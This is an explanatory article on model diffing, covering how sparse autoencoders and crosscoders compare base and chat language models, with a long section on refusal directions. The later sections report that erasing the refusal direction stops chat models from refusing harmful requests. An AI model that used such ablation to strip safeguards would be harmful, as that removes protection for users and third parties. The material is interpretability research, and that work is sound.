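# Features shared and introduced between base and chat models, as found with sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

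## Base models, chat models and the dictionaries used to compare them

A base model is a language model at the end of pretraining, the long phase in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since a list of questions is also a plausible document. A chat model is the same network after post-training, which trains it to answer, follow instructions, decline some requests and speak as an assistant. Developers usually start post-training with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate sample conversations. Preference training often follows, in which people or other models judge which of two answers is better and training shifts the model towards the preferred kind. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that succeed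 at some task. Post-training changes only the weights (the network's numerical parameters) and leaves the number and size of the layers the same, so layer 13 of a chat model corresponds to layer 13 of its base model.

Developers of open models often publish both a base version and an instruction-tuned chat version. Much of the research compares the two versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Post-training takes far less computation than pretraining, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect its changes to be limited in scope and argue that they may be easier to study than the whole network. These changes matter despite their size, because fine-tuning makes a model useful and often introduces problems such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

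### Activations and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers, which process text layer by layer. For each token the network keeps one running vector (2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B), and every layer adds something to it. An attention module adds information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP adds the result of its own computation at that token:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

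In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) expand this equation back to the first layer. The vector at layer ℓ equals the token's starting vector plus everything that each component has added up to that point. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation, and activations are the data used to compare base and chat models.

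The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret, and so are the individual neurons of the MLPs. Barez and colleagues define a neuron as polysemantic when it responds strongly to at least two distinct concepts and intervening on it changes behaviour connected with both. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions be almost, but not exactly, at right angles. This explanation builds on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If both ideas are right, it makes sense to look for directions.

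Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested whether such directions merely duplicate individual neurons. At Anthropic, they extracted about a million directions from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's production models. For 82% of the directions they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the direction. They also had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 random directions and 100 random neurons, then use the explanations to predict where each would be active. By this test, the directions were clearly more interpretable than the neurons.

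### Sparse autoencoders

The tool that found those directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on activations stored from one layer of a model. It rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has a decoder vector dᵢ, which is a direction in activation space, and a firing strength fᵢ, which is zero on most tokens. The encoder computes the firing strengths from the activation x:

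fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + tᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned encoder vector, tᵢ a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder adds the pieces back up, starting from a learned constant vector m:

x̂ = m + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Templeton and colleagues call the dictionary entries "features", but it is safer to use "latent" for an entry that training produced and "feature" for the concept it seems to represent.

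Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latents' firing strengths, each multiplied by the length ‖dᵢ‖ of its decoder vector. If the penalty left out ‖dᵢ‖, training could halve every firing strength and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

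Researchers want to keep L0 small, which is the number of latents that fire on a token, usually reported as an average. Training cannot minimise L0 directly, because weakening a latent from 0.3 to 0.2 does not change the count and so provides no gradient. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes the L1 penalty as an approximation to L0 that also weakens latents that ought to fire, which harms the reconstruction. Suppose the best reconstruction needs a latent with a unit-length decoder vector to fire at strength s. Training minimises (s − f)² + λf, where f is the latent's actual strength and λ is the weight of the penalty, and the minimum lies at f = s − λ/2. Every latent loses λ/2, and a latent that needed less than λ/2 does not fire.

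Their alternative, BatchTopK, drops the penalty. In a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest firing strengths and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the average L0 at k without tuning λ. The number of active latents can still vary widely between tokens, and in their test it ranged from one to more than 80. After training there is no batch to rank, so they use a fixed threshold, estimated by averaging the smallest firing strength kept in each of many batches.

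Every dictionary also comes with a fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Each had fewer than 300 latents firing on the average token and explained at least 65% of the variance. That can leave up to 35% of the variance outside the dictionary, and comparing latents cannot reveal differences there. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents never fired across ten million tokens.

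Researchers label a latent based on the texts on which it fires, and the label is a guess until someone tests it by intervening on the model. The standard intervention is steering, in which researchers add the latent's direction to the model's activations, or clamp its firing strength to a chosen value, and see how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, and the model started to identify itself as the bridge. When they raised a latent for code errors while the model read a correct program, the model produced an error message for a nonexistent bug. Such results are good evidence that a direction affects the model's output, but weaker evidence that it is *the* representation of a concept. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers refusal may be one of several structures in the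 network involved in refusal. They also warn that many SAE features may be non-causal or illusory.

### Crosscoders

An SAE describes one model. Anyone who trains one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model ends up with two dictionaries and the job of deciding which entries correspond, and randomness in SAE training makes that job harder. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoided the matching problem with a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary for both models at once. Researchers run the same text through the two models and take the pair of activations at the same token. The encoder reads both and produces one firing strength per latent:

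fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ(base) · h(base) + eᵢ(chat) · h(chat) + tᵢ)

Each latent then has two decoder vectors, one for each reconstruction:

ĥ(base) = m(base) + Σ fᵢ dᵢ(base)

ĥ(chat) = m(chat) + Σ fᵢ dᵢ(chat)

If post-training did not change a concept, the base and chat decoder vectors of its latent should have similar lengths. If only the chat model represents the concept, the base decoder vector should be close to zero.

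Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained one of the first public examples, with 16,384 latents, on the Gemma 2 2B pair. On average 81 latents fired per activation, and the reconstruction explained about 78% of the variance in each model. A reader asked how one dictionary could serve two models, and the reply was that it is essentially an SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end, with some minor additional details. One of those details decides whether the method finds differences at all. It is the form of the penalty:

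λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖)

If a feature's base vector has length b and its chat vector has length c, an SAE on the joined activations would penalize the length of the joined vector, √(b² + c²), while the crosscoder penalizes the sum b + c. If the chat vector has length 1 and the base vector grows from 0 to 0.1, the sum rises from 1 to 1.1, while the joined length rises from 1 to about 1.005. The increase in the crosscoder's penalty is therefore about twenty times larger.

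To weigh that penalty against the benefit, suppose the latent fires at strength 1, the base model represents the concept at strength s, and the chat vector's length is fixed at 1. A base vector of length b then leaves a squared error of (s − b)².

- With the sum, training minimises (s − b)² + λb. The best length is s − λ/2, and it is exactly zero whenever s is at or below λ/2.
- With the joined length, the penalty is flat at b = 0, while the error falls at a rate of 2s. Some positive length always pays, however faint the concept, as long as s is above zero.

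For λ = 0.4 and s = 0.1, the sum gives a base vector of zero and the joined length gives about 0.083. By symmetry, the sum can also remove a chat vector. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues likewise report that summing the lengths favours latents exclusive to one model and that the joined length does not produce them. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum throughout, though they note that the joined length gives a better trade-off between error and total L0 for anyone not interested in model-specific features.

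In the example, the base model still carries the concept at s = 0.1, but the crosscoder gives it a base vector of zero. This error turned out to be a large part of what went wrong in the first comparisons on Gemma 2 2B. Minder and colleagues use a BatchTopK crosscoder, whose loss has no term that penalizes a small nonzero base vector. It ranks each active latent by its activation times the sum of its two decoder norms and keeps the n × k highest-ranked across the batch.

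### The relative decoder norm

To sort latents into shared and exclusive, researchers reduce the two lengths to a single score, the relative decoder norm. Two formulas are in circulation. Minder and colleagues divide the difference by the larger length:

½ × (1 + (c − b) / max(c, b))

*Delta-Crosscoder (2026)*, a later variant of the method, divides one length by the sum of both, which for the chat model gives c / (c + b). Both papers credit the formula to Lindsey and colleagues. With c = 1.0 and b = 0.1, the first formula gives ½ × (1 + 0.9) = 0.95. The second gives 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91. The two agree at the ends and in the middle and drift apart in between:

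| Base length (chat length 1.0) | Divided by the larger length | Divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The usual cut-offs are those of Minder and colleagues: base-only from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9 to 1. Scores in the gaps belong to no class. With these cut-offs, a chat-only latent can have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector under the first formula, but only about a ninth as long under the second. A latent whose base vector is 0.15 times as long as its chat vector is therefore chat-only in a paper that uses the first formula and unclassified in one that uses the second. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead reserve "exclusive" for scores above 0.95 or below 0.05, and Kissane and colleagues accept 0.3 to 0.7 as shared.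 *Delta-Crosscoder* also puts the base length in the numerator, so 1 means base-specific and the example above scores 0.09.

Minder and colleagues found that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B has larger activation norms than the base version, which shifts the whole distribution of scores towards 1, including those of shared latents. The score also ignores direction, so two decoder vectors of equal length get 0.5 even if they point in quite different directions. Researchers therefore check the angle between them separately.

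### Model diffing, and two senses of "new"

Comparing models in this way is called model diffing, after the "diff" that programmers read when they review a change to software. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to 2018 and the Clarity team at OpenAI, an interpretability group that Chris Olah led. The hope was that a safety reviewer could look at what had changed since the last model instead of starting from scratch. An early written description appears in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a post by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. It describes a systematic way to compare models and find which high-level concepts differ, perhaps even over the course of a single training run. *Model Diffing*, a tag page on the forum LessWrong, credits the phrase to that post and its spread to Anthropic's interpretability team. The page also gives a narrower meaning that is now common,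 the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model.

Dictionaries are one way to compare base and chat models, but they take a lot of compute. *Diff Mining (2026)* compares the two models' next-token scores instead, and describes the crosscoder approach as computationally prohibitive. A dictionary does provide a list of candidate concepts, some of them marked as "new", a label that can mean two things.

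Post-training may give a chat model a direction that the base model lacks, or it may make an existing direction activate in new contexts. For example, a base model might have a direction for polite refusal that activates when a shopkeeper in a novel turns a customer away. If the same direction activates in the chat model when a user asks for something dangerous, the new behaviour uses a representation that the base model already had.

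Lindsey and colleagues match each kind of difference between the base and chat models to a method. An SAE trained on the base model and run on the chat model can only show directions learned from the base model, so any difference it finds is the chat model using existing abstractions in new places. A crosscoder describes the difference as abstractions that belong to only one of the models. They suspected that the crosscoder would be the better choice when fine-tuning takes up a larger share of the total training computation, and left the question of when to use each method to further work.

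The crosscoder does not separate the two senses cleanly, because each latent has one activation strength for both models. Suppose both models represent refusal along the same direction, but the chat model also activates it on some tokens where the base model does not. One latent cannot cover both sets of tokens, so Minder and colleagues conclude that the ideal crosscoder would use a shared latent for the common tokens and a second latent, with a base vector of zero, for the tokens where only the chat model is active. The second latent scores 1.0, as a new feature would, but its direction already exists in the base model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a similar effect in synthetic data. They drew the concepts of two artificial models from one pool and varied how often each concept was active in both models at once. The crosscoder represented concepts that were rarely active in both at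 once as exclusive to one model.

A score near 1 thus describes only the tokens on which a latent fires. To learn whether the direction itself is new, a researcher has to search for it in the base model's activations on other text. Minder and colleagues note, as one limit of their study, that the crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that post-training created from an existing one whose firing pattern has changed.

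## Autoencoders trained on a base model and run on its chat version

The simplest way to compare a base model with its chat version is to train an SAE on the base model alone and run it, unchanged, on the chat model's activations. If it reconstructs them about as well as an SAE trained on the chat model does, most of what the chat model represents probably lies along directions that the base model already had.

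In July 2024, Connor Kissane, Arthur Conmy, Neel Nanda and colleagues, who later trained the Gemma 2 2B crosscoder, ran base-model SAEs on chat models and found the first evidence that most features carry over. They used three pairs of base and chat models: Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. For each pair, they trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, both on the residual stream at the same middle layer. The Mistral SAEs had 131,027 latents at layer 16, and the others had 32,768, at layer 13 of Qwen and layer 9 of Gemma. All the training text came from the Pile, a large public collection of documents.

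### The splicing test

To test whether the SAE's reconstruction keeps the information the chat model uses, the group spliced it into the network. The chat model processes a text up to the chosen layer, the SAE reconstructs the activation at each token, and the later layers continue from the reconstruction. The group measured how much this raises the prediction loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

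On Pile text, Mistral's chat model had a loss of 1.70 when left alone, 1.80 with the base SAE spliced in and 1.78 with the chat SAE. To put these on a common scale, the group also set the layer's activations to zero, which raised the loss to 10.37. The share of loss recovered is then

(zeroed − spliced) / (zeroed − untouched) = (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) ≈ 98.85%

for the base SAE, against 99.01% for the chat SAE. The gap in explained variance was wider, at 60.9% against 69.2%. The results on all three chat models, on Pile text, were:

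| Chat model | SAE trained on | Active latents per token | Rise in loss | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | chat | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Mistral 7B | base | 126 | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | chat | 27 | 0.43 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base | 18 | 0.24 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat | 60 | 0.06 | 99.40% | 79.1% |
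| Gemma v1 2B | base | 219 | 6.99 | 25.32% | −1,499% |

On Qwen, the base SAE degraded the chat model's predictions less than the chat model's own SAE did, even though it explained 17 percentage points less of the variance. Transfer from chat to base was weaker for Mistral, where the chat SAE raised the base model's loss by 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the base SAE.

The Pile passages had no chat formatting, so the group also gave Mistral's chat model about 50 instructions and tested both SAEs on its answers. Both did worse than on the Pile, but their results were similar. The base SAE recovered 97.42% of the loss and the chat SAE recovered 97.67%.

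### What the two measures can hide

The loss recovered depends heavily on the zeroed baseline. Its loss of 10.37 is the natural logarithm of 32,000, the size of Mistral's vocabulary, so a model with that layer zeroed does no better than guessing uniformly among all tokens. Almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. On Mistral's own answers, the base SAE tripled the loss from 0.16 to 0.49 but still scored 97.42%. The group conceded that the baseline is very unrealistic and suggested converting the added loss into an equivalent amount of training compute instead.

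Loss can also rise only slightly because the text is less sensitive to the errors an SAE introduces. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, includes a test on the chat version with real chat histories. At layer 15, one SAE raised the base model's loss by 0.162 and the chat model's by only 0.090, with the same number of active latents. The paper attributes this to chat text being more robust to the disturbance, and does not claim that the SAE suits the chat model better. Loss on user messages is even harder to interpret, because post-training does not train models to predict what users write. Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that splicing in a base SAE from *Gemma Scope*, a similar set for Google's Gemma 2 models, sometimes lowered the loss on user prompts.

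A good loss score also does not prove that the SAE learned real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze or nearly froze parts of an SAE at random values and trained the rest. These SAEs matched fully trained ones on loss after splicing but explained less variance. The best of the BatchTopK versions reached 70%, compared with 80.5% for the fully trained SAE.

Explained variance has the opposite weakness, since it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not later layers use it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models in which a few enormous values make one direction account for most of the variance. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Dropping the first token of each text reduced that direction's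 share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B, so removing outliers this way may not fix the score.

A base SAE run on the chat model tends to look nearly perfect by loss but clearly worse by variance explained. Lieberum and colleagues saw this on Gemma 2 9B, where they had also trained SAEs on the chat model for comparison. They speculate that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features and also adds some chat-specific ones with little effect on next-token prediction. Missing the new features would then lower the variance explained but barely raise the loss. The results fit this explanation, but they aren't enough to distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires more strongly.

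Activation size is another complication. In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, ShayanShamsi ran a Gemma 2 9B base SAE on the chat model. The SAE averages 68 active latents on the base model, but it had around 100 on most tokens of the chat prompt and 5,245 on the first token. Conmy replied that chat models generally have larger activations, so more latents fire. This explanation fits Mistral's base SAE, which had 95 active latents per token on the base model and 126 on the chat model, but not Qwen's, whose count fell from 22 to 18. When Lieberum and colleagues scaled the chat activations down to the base model's average size, fewer latents fired, but the trade-off between sparsity and error got very slightly worse.

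### Where transfer fails

The figures in the table exclude tokens whose activations have extreme norms, which made up about 0.2% or less of the tokens in every model. Most were beginning-of-text tokens, and in Mistral many were newlines. An SAE trained on one model reconstructs the other model's outliers very poorly. Including them raised the base SAE's average squared error on Mistral's chat model from 1,327 to 724,350 and lowered its explained variance from 60.9% to 32.2%. The loss recovered fell only from 98.85% to 98.38%.

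The base SAE failed on the chat version of Gemma v1 2B even without the outliers. Splicing it in raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, close to the 12.45 that came from zeroing the layer. The explained variance was −1,499%, so the reconstruction was far worse than guessing the average activation. The group's explanation, based on a result from Tom Lieberum, is that the weights of Gemma v1's base and chat versions differ much more than is usual for fine-tuned models.

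A smaller project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, offers a check on that explanation. It ran existing base SAEs for Gemma v1 2B and Mistral 7B on other people's fine-tuned versions of those models, Gemma for Python code and Mistral for mathematics. Before using the SAEs, it compared the base and fine-tuned activations directly. Their average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. The SAE also transferred better on Mistral, where the rise in loss was 0.15 on the base model and 0.16 on the mathematics model, although explained variance fell from 68% to 58%. On Gemma, the rise in loss went from 0.51 on the base model to 4.21 on the Python model.

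They also sampled 1,000 latents from each dictionary, excluding those that fired extremely rarely or very often, and correlated each one's firing strengths in the base and chat models over the same tokens. The mean correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma, though about a tenth of the sampled Gemma latents scored above 0.8. Some latents may therefore carry over to the chat model even when the dictionary as a whole no longer works.

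This supports the idea that transfer depends on how much training has changed the model, and it suggests a way to predict transfer with little compute. But the Python model started from Gemma's chat version, which had already failed the test, so the results don't separate the effects of code training and the earlier chat training. The project also tested the SAEs only on their original training text, not on code or mathematics.

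The failure to transfer occurred in the first generation of Gemma. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) spliced a dictionary trained on the base model into both versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that loss rose by 0.863 on the base model and 0.886 on the chat model. The dictionary transferred well, though the increase in loss was already large on the base model. Lieberum and colleagues also found good transfer on Gemma 2 2B, as measured by variance.

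Base SAEs tend to transfer less well to chat models at the deepest layers. *Llama Scope* reports no significant degradation at any layer of the chat model except the last. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studies a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, and finds that base SAEs transfer to the instruction-tuned version except at the deepest layer tested. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a base SAE at the final layer of Qwen3 1.7B explained only about half the variance in the chat model. This is a plausible place for the two models to diverge, because activations near the output feed almost directly into the choice of the next token, which is what post-training trains.

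### Adapting a base dictionary to the chat model

Kissane's group addressed the outlier problem by fine-tuning the Mistral base SAE on 5 million of the chat model's activations, less than 1% of the 800 million tokens used to train the chat SAE from scratch. With every outlier included, explained variance rose from 32.2% to 65.4%, compared with 69.4% for the chat SAE. The fine-tuned SAE was sparser than the chat SAE, with 86 latents active per token instead of 101, but it raised the loss by 0.11, compared with 0.08 for the chat SAE. A similar run on Qwen used 2.5 million activations and came within two points of the chat SAE's explained variance. The group did not check whether the fine-tuned latents were as interpretable as those of an SAE trained from scratch.

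Google's team has since adopted the method. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made every chat-model SAE for the Gemma 3 family by fine-tuning the base SAE, this time on the chat models' own answers to user prompts. They note that this keeps the two dictionaries directly comparable. It also complicates the search for new features, because a dictionary that starts from the base model's latents may resemble them partly for that reason. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models, and for six of them the released SAEs were trained on the base version. Another approach is to train a dictionary on the chat model and then filter it by latent scaling, which Minder and colleagues use to measure how well a latent explains each model's activations.

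### What good transfer proves

At the middle layers of most pairs, the residual streams of base and chat models are very similar, so a base dictionary is a reasonable tool for studying the chat model. The chat model could still have new features that both measures miss, because they are averages over ordinary tokens. If the chat model has a new direction that is active on one token in a thousand and makes up a fifth of the activation's variance there, a dictionary that misses it completely loses only about 0.02 percentage points of explained variance. If the omission also adds 2 to the loss on each of those tokens, the average loss rises by 0.002, and Mistral's score would fall from 98.85% to about 98.83%. Both changes would be too small to notice, even if the direction determined whether the model answers a dangerous request.

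A dictionary can also reconstruct a new direction without having a latent for it. Mistral's activations have 4,096 dimensions and the dictionary has 131,027 directions, so a sum of enough old latents can approximate almost any vector. The reconstruction then looks accurate even though no single latent represents the new concept.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a follow-up by the same group, used refusal as a case study. It relied on the "refusal direction" that Arditi and colleagues had found in chat models, which is the average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones. The researchers trained two SAEs with the same size and settings on Qwen 1.5 0.5B's chat model, one on Pile text in chat formatting and one on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. On those conversations, the Pile SAE recovered 95.07% of the loss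 and the LMSYS SAE recovered 96.18%.

By that standard the Pile SAE was adequate. Yet it needed more than 32 latents to approximate the refusal direction better than one latent from the conversation SAE did. Of the three Pile SAE latents that contributed most to the approximation, one fired mainly at the end of the assistant's answers and another on newlines in text about chemistry. For each SAE, the researchers then found the latent closest to the refusal direction and removed that latent's direction from the model at every layer and token. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the conversation SAE's latent suppressed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself, and removing the Pile SAE's latent did worse. They suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for a dictionary of 32,768 latents to learn one for them.

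This weakens the original comparison. The base and chat SAEs of July 2024 were both trained on the Pile, so both could have missed the same rare concepts, and a small gap between them is weak evidence about concepts that neither had learned.

The follow-up also included SAEs trained on Qwen's base model, using the same conversations and Pile text. The base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. For this direction, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model, which hints that the base model may already represent something close to refusal when it reads a conversation. The evidence is thin because it comes from one SAE per combination of model and text, and only one model size, half a billion parameters.

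## Refusal in chat models: existing features that fire in new places

Refusal is a good place to check whether post-training adds features or reuses old ones, because it seems like something only a chat model does and a known direction in activation space controls it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found this direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters by taking the difference in average activation between harmful and harmless instructions. Erasing it from the residual stream stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

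In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that post-training mostly builds refusal out of features the base model already had. They call this feature drift, a systematic change in when existing features fire and how strongly.

### Base dictionaries on six chat models

They first repeated the transfer test on a wider set of models: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen 2.5 (3B and 7B). For each base model, they trained SAEs at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the network, on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned pretraining corpus. Each SAE had 65,536 latents and kept only the 100 strongest on each token.

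They then changed the text and the model one at a time. The share of variance that the SAE failed to explain rose by about 5 percentage points when the base model read chatbot conversations instead of web text, and by another 2 to 3 points when the chat model read the same conversations. Most of the increase therefore came from the unfamiliar text. In Qwen, the share barely changed at either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in its pretraining data.

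SAEs trained directly on the chat models still did about 9 points better, despite training on only a quarter as many tokens. The chat SAEs differed from the base SAEs in both the model and the training text, so the gap may not come from new chat features. The study did not include an SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations, which would have separated the two causes. *SharedSAE* (2026) suggests that such gaps can close without new latents. It fitted Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to a frozen dictionary, learned from several models including the base version, and came within 1% of the instruct model's own SAE. The fitting step matters because Galichin and colleagues ran their base SAEs on the chat models unchanged.

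### Measuring drift

The usual explanation for good transfer is that base and chat activations are nearly identical. Galichin and colleagues tested whether this explanation is sufficient by running both models on the same 10 million tokens of web text and keeping only the tokens where the cosine similarity between the two activations was below 0.9. The median share of tokens kept across the six models was 13.0% at the early layers, 17.1% at the middle layers and 12.7% at the late layers. They computed two ratios on these tokens.

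The explained ratio compares the base SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

explained ratio = ‖x(chat) − SAE(x(chat))‖² / ‖x(chat) − x(base)‖²

The ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the base SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The filter makes a low ratio easier to get, because it keeps only tokens where the denominator is large. For example, two activations of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 have a squared distance of 0.2. Any SAE that leaves less than a fifth of the squared length unexplained will therefore score below 1 on all such pairs, whatever post-training did.

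The intersection ratio is the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in at least one. If 100 latents fire in each model on some token and 40 of them are the same, then 100 + 100 − 40 = 160 latents fire in at least one model, and the ratio is 40/160 = 0.25. The measured values ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, which corresponds to about 18 to 67 shared latents when 100 are active in each model.

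Low overlap is the main evidence for drift. Measuring it with a fixed SAE has an advantage over comparing two separately trained dictionaries, because any change in which latents fire comes from the model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the same reason for running unchanged SAEs on Gemma 3 1B before and after further training.

The size of the overlap is harder to interpret. Galichin and colleagues accept that a low ratio could also mean that the SAE represents the chat activations badly, but they rule this out because the loss in variance explained is modest. That loss is an average over all tokens, though, and the filtered tokens are the ones where the models differ most. The comparison also lacks a baseline for how much the list changes when an activation moves equally far for an unrelated reason. A dictionary of 65,536 latents may contain several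 for closely related concepts, and a modest rotation of the activation could swap one for another with little change in meaning.

### Rebuilding the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B

The refusal study is more concrete. Galichin and colleagues computed the refusal direction of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B at layer 15, using activations at the last token before the answer. For every latent in the base SAE, they measured how much more it fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once in the chat model and once in the base model. They took the latents with the largest differences from each list and looked for the combination of decoder vectors, with no negative weights, that came closest to the refusal direction. The cosine similarities were:

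| Latents used | Picked from the chat model's activations | Picked from the base model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only 5 of the 64 latents were on both lists, so harmful requests activated mostly different latents from the same dictionary in the two models.

Removing the combination of 64 chat-picked latents made the chat model much less likely to refuse harmful requests, with about the same effect as removing the true refusal direction. Adding the combination made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. The base-picked combination had a much weaker effect in both tests.

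A cosine of 0.51 means that the best combination of chat-picked latents accounts for 0.51², or about 26%, of the refusal direction's squared length, leaving nearly three quarters unaccounted for. The base-picked latents account for about 12%. Both shares are well above chance, since 64 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would capture about 3% on average.

The design also creates some of the contrast between the two lists. The target is the chat model's difference between harmful and harmless requests, so latents picked from that difference in the chat model have an advantage over latents picked from the base model. The chat model also received each request in its chat template, with activations taken from the last template token, while the base model received it as plain text followed by a line break, with activations taken from the line break. Some of the apparent drift may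 come from using different tokens.

The cause of the missing three quarters is unclear. The chat model may have directions that the base model lacks, which an SAE trained on the base model cannot capture. Using a crosscoder on the same model, Minder and colleagues did find several refusal-related latents that qualified as chat-specific.

The base dictionary may instead be missing concepts that the base model has. Galichin and colleagues trained their base SAEs only on web text, and *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* had already shown that web text gave a poor dictionary for refusal. Repeating the reconstruction with a base SAE trained on conversations would show how much of the unexplained part is new in the chat model.

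### Refusal before post-training

If refusal comes from features the base model already has, base models might be able to refuse too. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested three base models and their chat versions on 100 harmful instructions, counting answers that opened with stock phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average and the chat models 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests.

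They also added the chat model's refusal direction to the base model. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, this made the base model refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and erasing the direction nearly eliminated refusals. Evidently, the later layers of these base models could already turn this direction into a refusal.

Both base models date from after ChatGPT's release, so their pretraining text may have included ChatGPT's refusals. The group therefore tested LLaMA 1 7B, whose web text predates ChatGPT, against Vicuna, a chat model built from it. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna gave long moral explanations. Steering with the base model's own direction often produced what the group calls an "incompetent refusal", in which the model says it doesn't understand the request or can't help. Erasing the direction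 did not stop the base model from refusing. Post-training seems to have changed more in this pair, although the group notes that LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model.

A commenter doubted that the newer base models were purely pretrained and suggested testing Pythia, an openly documented model. The reply reported that Pythia 12B, pretrained on the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt began by describing a polite and helpful assistant, it refused all of them, often by claiming it was unable to help. A model can therefore refuse without any post-training, but how often it does so depends heavily on the prompt.

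Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that refusal directions transferred poorly from base to chat models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with that of the instruct version. Adding the instruct model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Erasing the base direction reduced the instruct model's refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 95%. They also report limited transfer from base to chat in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, although the chat direction had worked on the base version of both models.

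The one exception was a version of Llama 3.1 8B with only supervised fine-tuning, where the base direction caused refusals on 85% of harmless requests. That version was trained with a different recipe than the instruct model, so the result does not show at which stage of post-training the direction changed.

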